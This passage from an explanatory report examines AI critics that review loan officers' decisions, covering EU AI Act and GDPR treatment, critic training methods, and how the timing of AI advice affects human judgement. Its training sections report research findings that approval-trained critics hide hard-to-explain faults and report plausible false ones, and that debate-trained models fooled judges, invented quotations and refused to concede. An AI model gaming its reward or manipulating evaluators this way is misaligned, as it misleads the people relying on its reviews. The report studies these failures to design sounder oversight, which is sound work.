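The draft's examples seem to favour a critic that only flags errors, but the same passage adds that an improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. That condition is awkward to apply even to a critic that only flags errors. A critic that tells the officer about the double-counted bonus is plainly flagging an error in finished work, but if the officer then refuses the loan, the flag has led to a change in the applicant's economic position.

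A provider could reply that the officer made the change. The draft partly supports this, because its example of a system that goes too far is one that supplies the different solution itself. Under the draft, what the system is intended to do also matters, and a provider may sincerely intend only to point out mistakes.

The general test makes that reply hard to defend for a critic that regularly reverses decisions. Under the Act's explanatory text, a system is exempt only if it does not affect the content of a decision, and therefore its result, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The bank's critic changes 77 decisions in every 1,000, and officers accept more than six in ten of its objections. Anyone who designs and sells it to reduce lending errors must expect it to change who gets a loan. The draft's discussion of the conditions sets no number of reversals at which influence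 becomes material, so a provider could argue that this critic is exempt, but the cautious reading is that it is not. A tool that flags a missing signature, or a sum that the officer copied wrongly into the offer letter, fits the exemption much better.

On this reading, the exemption suits critics that rarely change anything, so those that correct the most errors are the least likely to qualify. That result is defensible, because a critic that can correct 50 bad decisions can also spoil 27 good ones, and the high-risk requirements exist to control effects of that size. But it also means that a bank can't settle how the law treats its system by calling it a "critic" or by giving the officer the final say.

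A lending critic may also fail to qualify because the exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person such as their economic situation or reliability. Reporting an arithmetical mistake arguably evaluates only the officer's sums, but many useful comments on a loan file evaluate the applicant, for example by describing their income as unstable. A critic that reviews only loans to companies, without assessing anyone's personal finances, avoids the problem because the listed use covers only the creditworthiness of natural persons.

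A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. Under the draft, a critic and another AI that produces credit scores count as one system if their outputs together materially influence a decision, even if the critic alone would have been exempt.

These readings could still change. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the consultation would close on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have been published by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow them.

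Providers also have more time to comply, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as lending, which were due to start in August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June to the amendments that include the delay. The new start date is 2 December 2027, according to the timeline kept by the Parliament's research service in European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

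### When the person who decides follows the machine: the SCHUFA ruling

An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to such systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and those to which the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

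The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that Article 22 can apply to credit scores, even though on its face it does not cover a system that only informs a human decision maker. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA what data it was based on. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

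The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, which would say it had decided nothing, and the lender generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

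The Court treated SCHUFA's scores as decisions because of what lenders did with them, even though the scores did not bind anyone. On the scale above, they were closest to a comment that the lender opens and reads. The draft guidelines on the AI Act start from what the provider intends a system to do, before anyone uses it. A critic could therefore be exempt under the AI Act when it goes on sale and still produce automated decisions under the GDPR a year later, once officers have stopped overriding it.

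Applying the ruling to a critic takes some inference, because SCHUFA's scores came before the lender's decision, while a critic objects after the officer has already judged the file. A lender that simply follows a score has made no such judgement. If officers override 47 of 124 objections after checking the documents, it is hard to say that the bank's decisions are solely automated. If they accept all 124, the objections determine the outcome of those cases about as completely as a low SCHUFA score did, and the officers' earlier judgement makes no difference to the applicants. The 876 files without an objection would remain human decisions in either case.

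The ruling also affects who is responsible. The Court treated the credit agency as the maker of the decision, although the agency had no part in the lender's contract. By the same logic, a company that runs a critic for several banks might owe applicants the protections of Article 22, even if its sales contract assigns all the decisions to the banks.

Article 22 could still change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a wider reform of digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) warned that the new wording could make automated decisions the default in areas such as credit and reduce human intervention to a formality. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text among the member states had dropped the rewrite.

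The member states agreed their negotiating position on the reform on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The GDPR was still unamended at that point, because talks on the final text could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. If a bank introduces a lending critic in early 2027 and the GDPR has not been amended by then, the bank will have to consider Article 22 from the first day, months before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.

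## Training or choosing the critic model

A bank can decide what effect an objection has, but the critic mostly determines how often its objections are right. Most banks will probably buy a critic instead of training one, but knowing how developers train critics still helps, because training can reward objections that people like over ones that improve decisions.

### Faults a critic recognises but does not report

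Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained the critic in the OpenAI experiment described earlier to imitate critiques of summaries written by people. Its bad suggestions did not seem to mislead the raters much. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters. However, the critic's help produced the largest increase in the number of minor flaws found.

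The same model also learned to write summaries and to estimate the probability that a summary contained a flaw. The researchers could therefore test whether it recognised flaws that its critiques did not convey:

1. The model writes two summaries of the same text.
2. It estimates the probability that each summary is flawed, and the researchers pick the one with the lower probability.
3. It also writes a critique of each summary. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the fault is, and the researchers pick the summary with the less serious fault.
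4. People rate the summaries picked by each method.

If the probability estimates pick better summaries than the critiques do, the model detects some problems that the critiques leave out. Guessing would score 50% in this comparison and a perfect method only 75%, because each method's choice is compared with a random pick from the same two summaries. Half the time the random pick is the same summary, which counts as half a win.

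The probability estimates did better on summaries, but the critiques did better on addition problems and a set of reading-comprehension questions. The method may give critiques an unfair advantage, since the model can offer a doubtful criticism and rely on the person to reject it.

Some of the gap may come from guesses about the writer rather than hidden knowledge of specific faults. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could recognise a writer's style and guess that this writer's summaries are often flawed. A lending critic might similarly rate a file as high-risk for errors because it comes from a careless branch. That could be a good reason to have a second officer read the file, but it gives the first officer no specific fault to check.

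A risk score can also miss faults that a written critique would catch. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to classify computer code as sound or faulty. In the 10% of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, written critiques still caught about 54% of the bugs. A bank therefore has some reason to use both a score and written objections if its critic can provide them.

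### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues' main project was CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for code written by ChatGPT. A person who cannot find a bug also cannot tell whether a critique has missed it, which makes critiques of difficult code hard to rate. The researchers dealt with this by paying contractors to plant bugs:

1. A contractor edits a piece of ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as a reviewer would. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractor is supposed to check that an existing critic misses each one in at least one of three attempts.
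2. Models write three critiques of the altered code. The contractor rates them alongside the original description of the bug. The ratings cover whether a critique mentions the planted bug, whether it misses other serious problems, and whether it contains invented problems or nitpicks, which are trivial complaints. The contractor also gives an overall rating.
3. The researchers train a reward model, which is a separate model that predicts the overall ratings.
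4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. When the finished critic reviews code, a search procedure generates 28 critiques and chooses among them.

The search makes the critic begin each comment by quoting a passage of the code. It generates four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each of those in four new ways, for four rounds in total. It then chooses the critique with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each quoted passage. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms. OpenAI can therefore adjust this balance without retraining the critic.

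Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Planting bugs made their ratings more consistent, because they agreed more when they knew of a specific bug that the critiques should mention. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

The researchers then tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier reviewer had noticed. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

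| Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a contractor working alone | 62.8% |
| A contractor with CriticGPT or a contractor working alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |

This explains why the paper's abstract uses the well-known 63% figure for the comparison with people, while OpenAI's announcement uses it for the comparison with ChatGPT. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and took about 50 minutes over each review. However, they were often unfamiliar with the software libraries involved, and the researchers accept that some people could outperform the models. CriticGPT is also based on GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models.

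Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted contractors. They often deleted comments and less often added their own, so they were useful mainly for removing bad objections. A bank should not assume that its officers will find the faults the critic misses.

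CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, then showed the answers it criticised to a second reviewer, along with the critiques. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer found that the critique identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw no critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of that difference may be because CriticGPT picked out worse answers, not because its critiques helped reviewers see the problems.

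An experiment in the paper's appendix measured whether critiques helped people choose correctly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that worked and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. A critique of each solution did not significantly improve their choices. The critic was an early version without the search procedure, and it had one attempt at each critique, whereas the researchers generated many solutions to find a suitable pair. A stronger critic might do better, but the result shows that a critic can catch more bugs and write critiques that people prefer without helping them decide correctly in a harder task.

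### Rewarding approval or right decisions

An approval reward and a decision reward can score the same objection differently. Suppose a developer trains a lending critic with an approval reward. The critic gains a point when a rater accepts its objection and loses a point when the rater rejects it. A decision reward would instead give it a point for turning a wrong decision into a right one and take a point away for turning a right decision into a wrong one. Under both rewards, the critic scores zero if it raises no objection.

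| Objection | Chance that the person accepts it | Average approval reward | Average decision reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and easy to check | 90% | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| True but hard to explain | 30% | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| False but plausible | 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 |

Training with the approval reward teaches the critic to leave out real faults that are hard to explain, and to report hallucinated ones if they are plausible enough. Nitpicks can also score well, because they are often true and easy to confirm even when they don't matter to the decision. The decision reward favours true objections, even when they are hard to explain, and discourages false ones. The critic's silence in this example is a side effect of scoring, and a later section discusses critics that stay silent deliberately.

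CriticGPT's training reduced these problems but did not remove them. The contractors knew about the planted bug, so they could tell when a critique had missed it, but they had no reference for checking its other claims. They were told to mark down nitpicks, yet CriticGPT still produced many more nitpicks and invented bugs than human reviewers did.

A decision reward is harder to use because someone has to know the right decision, which a bank seldom learns for the loans it refuses. The reward also reinforces any argument that leads to the right decision, even a false one. If the critic invents a discrepancy in a payslip and the officer therefore refuses a loan that really was unsound, the critic still gets the full reward. Persuasive presentation can also increase the reward. If bold type and urgent language raise the acceptance rate of a true objection from 30% to 50%, the average reward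 rises from 0.3 to 0.5, although the evidence is the same.

A third option is to reward the critic for winning an argument. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, unchanged during training, judged whether each solution was correct. The judge voted eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The critic received the rest, so if the solver won six votes, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

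Training with a critic produced a better solver. Without one, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by adding remarks that imitated the judge's words. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver directly for correct answers. Training with the critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap without using the correct answers.

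The critic learned some bad tactics. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to. It also nitpicked ambiguities in the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic regularly invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capitals, and it easily swayed the judge.

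In early experiments with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless it is restricted in some way.

These tactics may do less harm in training than when a bank reviews loans. Kenton and colleagues mainly wanted a better solver, so a few false objections matter little if the solver still improves. But a false objection to a loan can affect a real applicant.

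The researchers also tried using the correct answers to reward the critic. One version only had to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this accurately. Another was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, and it improved slowly. The researchers suspect the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent to provide a clear signal. The model could learn to recognise a wrong answer more easily than to persuade the judge, which resembles the gap in the summary experiment.

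### Do critics help the judge decide correctly?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong AI model answer programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judge whether each answer was correct. They did no extra training. In some runs, the judge read only the answer and the answering model's defence of it. In others, it also read the view of a critic, which was free to agree with the answer. They measured the judge's accuracy and tried to explain when a critic improves it.

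The researchers tested five pairs of models. In three of them, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers. These judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

In the pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the others, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were AI models, but the pattern fits the earlier point that a critic is most useful to an officer who can test its objections. Further rounds of argument between the critic and the answering model had no measurable effect, so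 a bank that wants short reviews may not need them.

Studies with human judges have had mixed results. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 192 people answered difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. They could discuss each question with the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with the model's guidance on how to check its claims. With or without that guidance, they became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

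Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI model did better than either people or the model alone. They concluded that part of this success probably came from people knowing things the model did not. Someone who answers the questions they know and accepts the AI's answer to the rest can do better than either alone, even if they are bad at spotting the AI's mistakes. A bank that tests a critic should therefore also calculate how its officers would have done if they had accepted every objection.

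Debate has produced more encouraging results when people are the judges. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, whereas a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy among people who questioned a single adviser instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

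These figures may make debate look better than it would be in a bank. The people who read debates started almost nine points below the 50% that guessing would achieve, so they could have gained that much by guessing the second time. The single adviser also had to argue for an assigned answer, which was false in half of the sessions. A lending critic that objects only when it finds a fault should be more useful than such an adviser.

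Some older debate results transfer even less well because the judges could not see all the evidence. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges answered questions about a story but saw only the passages the debaters quoted. A loan officer normally has the whole file, so a critic has less to reveal.

Carro and colleagues also repeated the experiment with AI judges, with inconsistent results. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. So a vendor that has tested its critic only with an AI playing the loan officer has not shown how the critic will affect real officers.

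The study also suggests some ways to use a critic with people. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with about 61% for all judges in that analysis. When the researchers combined several people's separate votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, but letting people discuss the debate added nothing. For a very large loan, a bank could have several officers read the critic's objections and vote independently.

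### Choosing a critic

One of the bank's main choices is how readily the critic should object. A critic with high recall reports most real faults but usually raises more false alarms. The table compares three settings of the same critic on the bank's 1,000 applications. Officers alone would get 100 of these wrong. As before, officers act on about 71% of true objections and half of false ones. The last column covers only the 200 hard applications, where officers alone would make 80 errors.

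| Setting | Real errors reported | Sound files with a false objection | Errors left in all 1,000 files | Errors left in the 200 hard files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 2% | 73 | 53 |
| Standard | 70% | 6% | 77 | 44 |
| Thorough | 85% | 12% | 93 | 39 |

The cautious setting is best if the critic reviews every file, and the thorough setting is best for the hard ones. With these acceptance rates, an extra objection reduces errors on average only if it has at least a 41% chance of being true. Moving from the standard to the thorough setting adds 15 true objections and 54 false ones across all the files, so only 22% of the extra objections are true, compared with about 62% in the hard files. A bank should therefore prefer a critic whose threshold it can adjust for different kinds of application. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that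 OpenAI favoured fewer false alarms over finding every bug in its own code reviewer, so that developers would keep trusting it.

A vendor may know its critic's false alarm rate much better than its recall, because checking objections takes less work than looking for missed faults. The dataset *Counsel* (2026) has this limitation, because people reviewed AI critics' comments on AI agents' work only in attempts where a critic had reported at least one fault. The reviews show how many reported faults were real, but not how many the critics missed in the attempts they passed. A bank can make its own estimate of recall by comparing the critic's objections to a random sample of old files with a full review of the same files.

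The bank could also require each objection to name a document, quote the relevant passage and explain how it affects the decision, so that officers can check it. Software can discard any objection whose quotation does not appear in the file, which would stop invented quotations like those Kenton and colleagues observed. It would not catch a real quotation that the critic misinterprets, so an officer still has to read the passage. A length limit and plain formatting would leave the critic less room for persuasion. The bank could also ask the critic to include the best evidence against its own objection, given Recchia and colleagues' finding about reading both sides.

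Requiring evidence can exclude real faults that are hard to document. A critic might assign a high risk to a file because many small details look odd together, even though it can't cite any one of them as an error. To avoid losing that warning, the bank could send some files with high risk scores but no documented objections to a second officer, who reviews them from the beginning without seeing the score. The first officer would not have to answer a vague suspicion, and the bank could learn whether the scores identify real errors.

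The last choice is which model to use as the critic. If officers draft their assessments with an AI assistant, a critic from another company's model family is a sensible default, although the earlier evidence on correlated errors shows that the two will still share some mistakes. Carro and colleagues found some support for mixing models. In panels of seven AI judges that mixed several models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after the judges discussed a debate. In panels made up of copies of one model, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

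Some developers use the same model to produce work and to criticise it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) explains that OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer are both part of its Codex model. This can work if the model is better at finding faults than at avoiding them, or if the reviewer has tools that the writer did not use. For instance, the reviewer of a loan file might search a company register.

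The critic does not have to be the model that does the work best. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the test questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95.3% of the verdicts in its critiques. Agreement between two AI models does not prove that both are right. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a critic must still judge the work better than the person it advises. A bank can test candidates for this on old files that officers prepared with the assistant and whose errors the bank has since discovered. It should compare how many of those errors each candidate finds, and how many false objections each raises to files without errors, before it considers which company made the model.

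## Deciding when people see the criticism

Once the bank has chosen a critic, it must decide when its officers see the comments. The critic could comment on the application before the officer judges it, perhaps pointing out that the applicant's bonus appears twice. It could comment on each part of the assessment as the officer works on it. Or it could wait until the officer has recorded a decision and then object.

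An early comment shows the officer which parts of the file need attention, but it also carries the greatest risk of anchoring, because the officer hasn't yet formed a view to compare it with. A comment during the work is the easiest to act on, since the officer can correct the income figure before calculating anything from it. But an officer who gets used to such comments may wait for them instead of looking for faults. When a comment comes after the decision is recorded, the officer can compare it with their own independent view, notice a disagreement and ask who is right. But correcting the decision then means reopening a finished file and perhaps admitting a mistake.

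*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls an AI a "concurrent reader" if the radiologist sees its results while interpreting the scan, and a "second reader" if the results appear afterwards. Most experiments on timing use an AI that offers an answer, such as a diagnosis, rather than one that objects to an answer. They are still a useful guide, because an objection to an approval also points towards an answer.

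### How the order affects the decision

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by how far pathologists moved from their own earlier estimates towards the AI's. On average, the pathologists moved about halfway. For example, a pathologist who had estimated 30% tumour cells and then saw an AI estimate of 50% would typically have answered about 40%. Pathologists moved towards the AI's estimate whether it was better or worse than their own.

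Advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) includes an experiment with 853 participants. People who saw AI advice without asking for it said they didn't know 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw none. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate to only 7%. Similarly, a loan officer who sees the critic's view first may decide on an application when they should have asked the applicant for another document.

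In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues varied when radiologists saw an AI's results. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the results and could revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The gap was 11 percentage points for non-urgent findings and two for critical ones, possibly because the radiologists took more care over those.

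On findings where experts usually agree, people who saw the AI's flags early were slightly more accurate than those who saw them late when the AI was right (96% against 94%), but less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy at 91% with early flags and 90% with late ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone reached 94%.

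If the AI is much better than the person, being pulled towards its answer mostly helps. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85% and those who wrote their own answers first scored 82%, not a significant difference. Doctors without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored about 87%. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher.

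An experiment with puzzles found the opposite. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People without AI got 33% of the answers right. Those who could consult ChatGPT throughout got 49%, and those who could consult it only after a chance to answer alone got 67%.

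ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the people who had it throughout did worse mainly because they asked it fewer questions, an average of 0.6 compared with 1.3 from people who had first tried alone. The second group also saw each puzzle twice, which may explain part of its advantage. In the two medical experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so people didn't have to realise that they needed help. If a bank's officers have to open the critic's comments themselves, a first attempt might make them more likely to do so, but if the comments appear automatically, showing them early mostly increases their influence on the officers' decisions.

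Each of these experiments compares two timings, so none of them ranks all three.

### Does recording a first judgement solve anchoring?

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to make officers record a decision before they see any comments. The record also helps measure the critic's influence, as a later section explains. A critic that comments only on completed decisions is also more likely to qualify for an exemption under the EU AI Act.

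But people can become attached to a judgement once they have recorded it. The veterinary radiologists who recorded their diagnoses first changed only 70 of 10,560 after seeing the AI's results. When they and the AI disagreed, they revised about 5% of their diagnoses, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the early group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. If loan officers revised their decisions at the same rate, the bank's 124 objections per 1,000 applications would change about six decisions. The critic would do very little harm, but the bank would have little reason to pay for it.

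The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study were much more willing to revise their answers than the radiologists. After seeing the AI's opinion, they improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The way the AI presented its opinion may explain the difference. The radiologists saw flags and percentages, whereas the doctors read a comparison that showed where the two assessments disagreed and commented on each. The doctors also had to state whether they were keeping or changing their answers. A bank that wants officers to reconsider a decision should probably show them the reason for the criticism and ask them to respond.

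Recording a first judgement can also take time, though the evidence is mixed. The radiologists spent about the same time per image in both groups. Everett and colleagues' doctors took about a minute longer per case when they answered first, compared with ten and a half minutes otherwise, and the difference was significant only after the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review of studies of lung scans, reports that AI shortened reading time when radiologists saw its results while reading the scan and lengthened it when they saw them afterwards. In the two studies that compared these timings, radiologists found about two percentage points more of the nodules when they saw the results afterwards. For the bank, one extra minute per file comes to about 17 hours per 1,000 applications,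 most of it spent on files the critic does not object to.

The critic can also anchor on the officer's decision. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't. A critic that reads the officer's reasons for approving a loan may therefore be more likely to miss flaws in those reasons. The bank can prevent this by having the critic assess the application before seeing the officer's decision, and hiding that assessment until the officer has decided.

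### Criticising the reasons instead of offering an answer

Another way to reduce anchoring is for the AI to question a person's reasoning without revealing its own conclusion. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built such a system and tested it on predicting whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price:

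1. The person makes a prediction, selects the features of the house that support it, and states how confident they are.
2. The AI calculates how probable that prediction is given only those features, then repeats the calculation with a feature added or removed.
3. If the change shifts the probability by more than four percentage points in a way that suggests a weakness, the system asks how it would affect the person's own confidence.
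4. The person answers, and only then sees the AI's figure and a comparable figure from past sales. They can then revise the prediction.

Suppose someone predicts a high price because the house is large and in good condition. Based on those two features, the AI gives that prediction a 67% chance of being right. Including the three bedrooms raises the chance to 78%, so the AI asks about the bedrooms. It also presents the strongest argument it can find for a different price band, but never reveals which band it would choose from all the information.

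The researchers compared this system with three alternatives in an experiment with 402 people. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and one saw evidence for and against each price band. The AI was right in 80% of the test cases. When it was wrong, people whose reasoning the system questioned ended up with the AI's answer 54% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw its prediction. But when it was right, they failed to reach its answer 28% of the time, compared with 20% for those who saw its prediction.

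The second effect was larger because the AI was usually right. In 100 predictions, questioning people's reasoning would keep them from reaching the AI's wrong answer in two or three cases and its right answer in about six. At these rates, questioning would do more good than harm only if the AI were wrong in at least 38% of cases, even assuming that everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one. Consistent with this, people who saw the AI's prediction were significantly more accurate than people working alone, while those whose reasoning was questioned did not differ significantly from any other group.

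They also found the task more demanding and were no better at later predictions without help. Of the 102 who gave a usable answer, 75 would have preferred a direct recommendation. The method seemed to help people who described themselves as very familiar with AI, although that was one of several subgroups the researchers examined. A bank might therefore try it with experienced officers on hard applications, where the critic's own conclusion is less reliable, and accept that it will be slower.

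### Errors of commission and omission

Tian and colleagues' results involve a trade-off between trusting an AI too much and too little. Trusting a critic too much can lead the officer to follow a wrong objection, such as one based on a hallucinated flaw (an error of commission), or to miss a fault because the critic did not flag it (an error of omission).

Both errors count towards the disruption rate if the officer would have decided correctly alone. The 3% in the bank's example covers only hallucinated flaws. If the critic's silence led officers to miss faults in another 1% of the decisions they would have got right alone, the bank would make nine more errors per 1,000 applications, or 86 instead of 77.

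Errors of commission are easy to overcount because a person who agrees with a wrong AI prediction might have made the same mistake without it. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw a wrong AI prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and in 93 of those their final diagnosis matched it. The same pathologists had also diagnosed the cases without AI, and in 81 of the 93 they had been wrong then too. In only 12 had they changed a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. The AI did not cause the original mistake in the other 81, though it may have made the pathologist more confident in it.

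Omission is harder to observe because there is no comment to follow. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment gives a hint, since their AI flagged a finding only when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just below and just above that threshold had similar scores, but the early group reported 20% of those just below and 48% of those just above. The late group, who had judged the X-rays before seeing any flags, reported 25% and 40%. Early flags therefore appear to have drawn attention to flagged findings and perhaps away from unflagged ones, although the five-point difference below the threshold could be chance.

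An AI might prevent omissions by saying when it has no view. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause acute respiratory failure, separately or together. The clinicians read real cases of it and decided whether to give the standard treatment for each condition. They judged three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, the AI's prediction for at least one condition was potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong.

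The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. These clinicians had to confirm beforehand that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI withheld its prediction or would have done so.

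| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that the message did not mean this. Or the conditions for which they saw a prediction may have been more prominent in their minds. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only two among those who had, but the experienced group also differed in other ways, such as age and training.

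The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the rise from 31%. After collecting the data, the researchers also discovered a problem with the selection of cases. The comparison between the last two columns is more reliable because it uses random assignment. It suggests that clinicians missed about as many needed treatments when the AI abstained as when it showed them mostly wrong predictions.

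The same problem arises whenever an AI critic checks only part of a loan file. If it comments on the applicant's debts and adds that it has no view on their income, the loan officer may assume the income is fine. Instead of the disclaimer, the bank could give the officer a task, such as comparing the tax return with the bank statements, and show it before the critic's other comments. None of these experiments tried this, so the bank would have to test it.

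### How people work when they expect a review

If an officer records a first judgement before seeing the critic's comments, the comments cannot influence that judgement, but the expectation of criticism still can. An officer who knows that a critic will read the file may take more or less care, or may choose the decision less likely to draw an objection. This can happen even if the critic never objects.

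Tennis offers unusually clear evidence because cameras record where the ball lands. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) studies Hawk-Eye, a camera system that men's professional tournaments began using in 2006 to review line calls. Officials first call a ball in or out without seeing the system's assessment. If a player challenges the call and Hawk-Eye's ruling differs, that ruling replaces the call in front of the whole stadium. Hawk-Eye is therefore a decision maker for challenged calls, not a critic. The researchers compared officials' first calls in 589 matches with review and 109 matches in which the cameras were running but players could not challenge.

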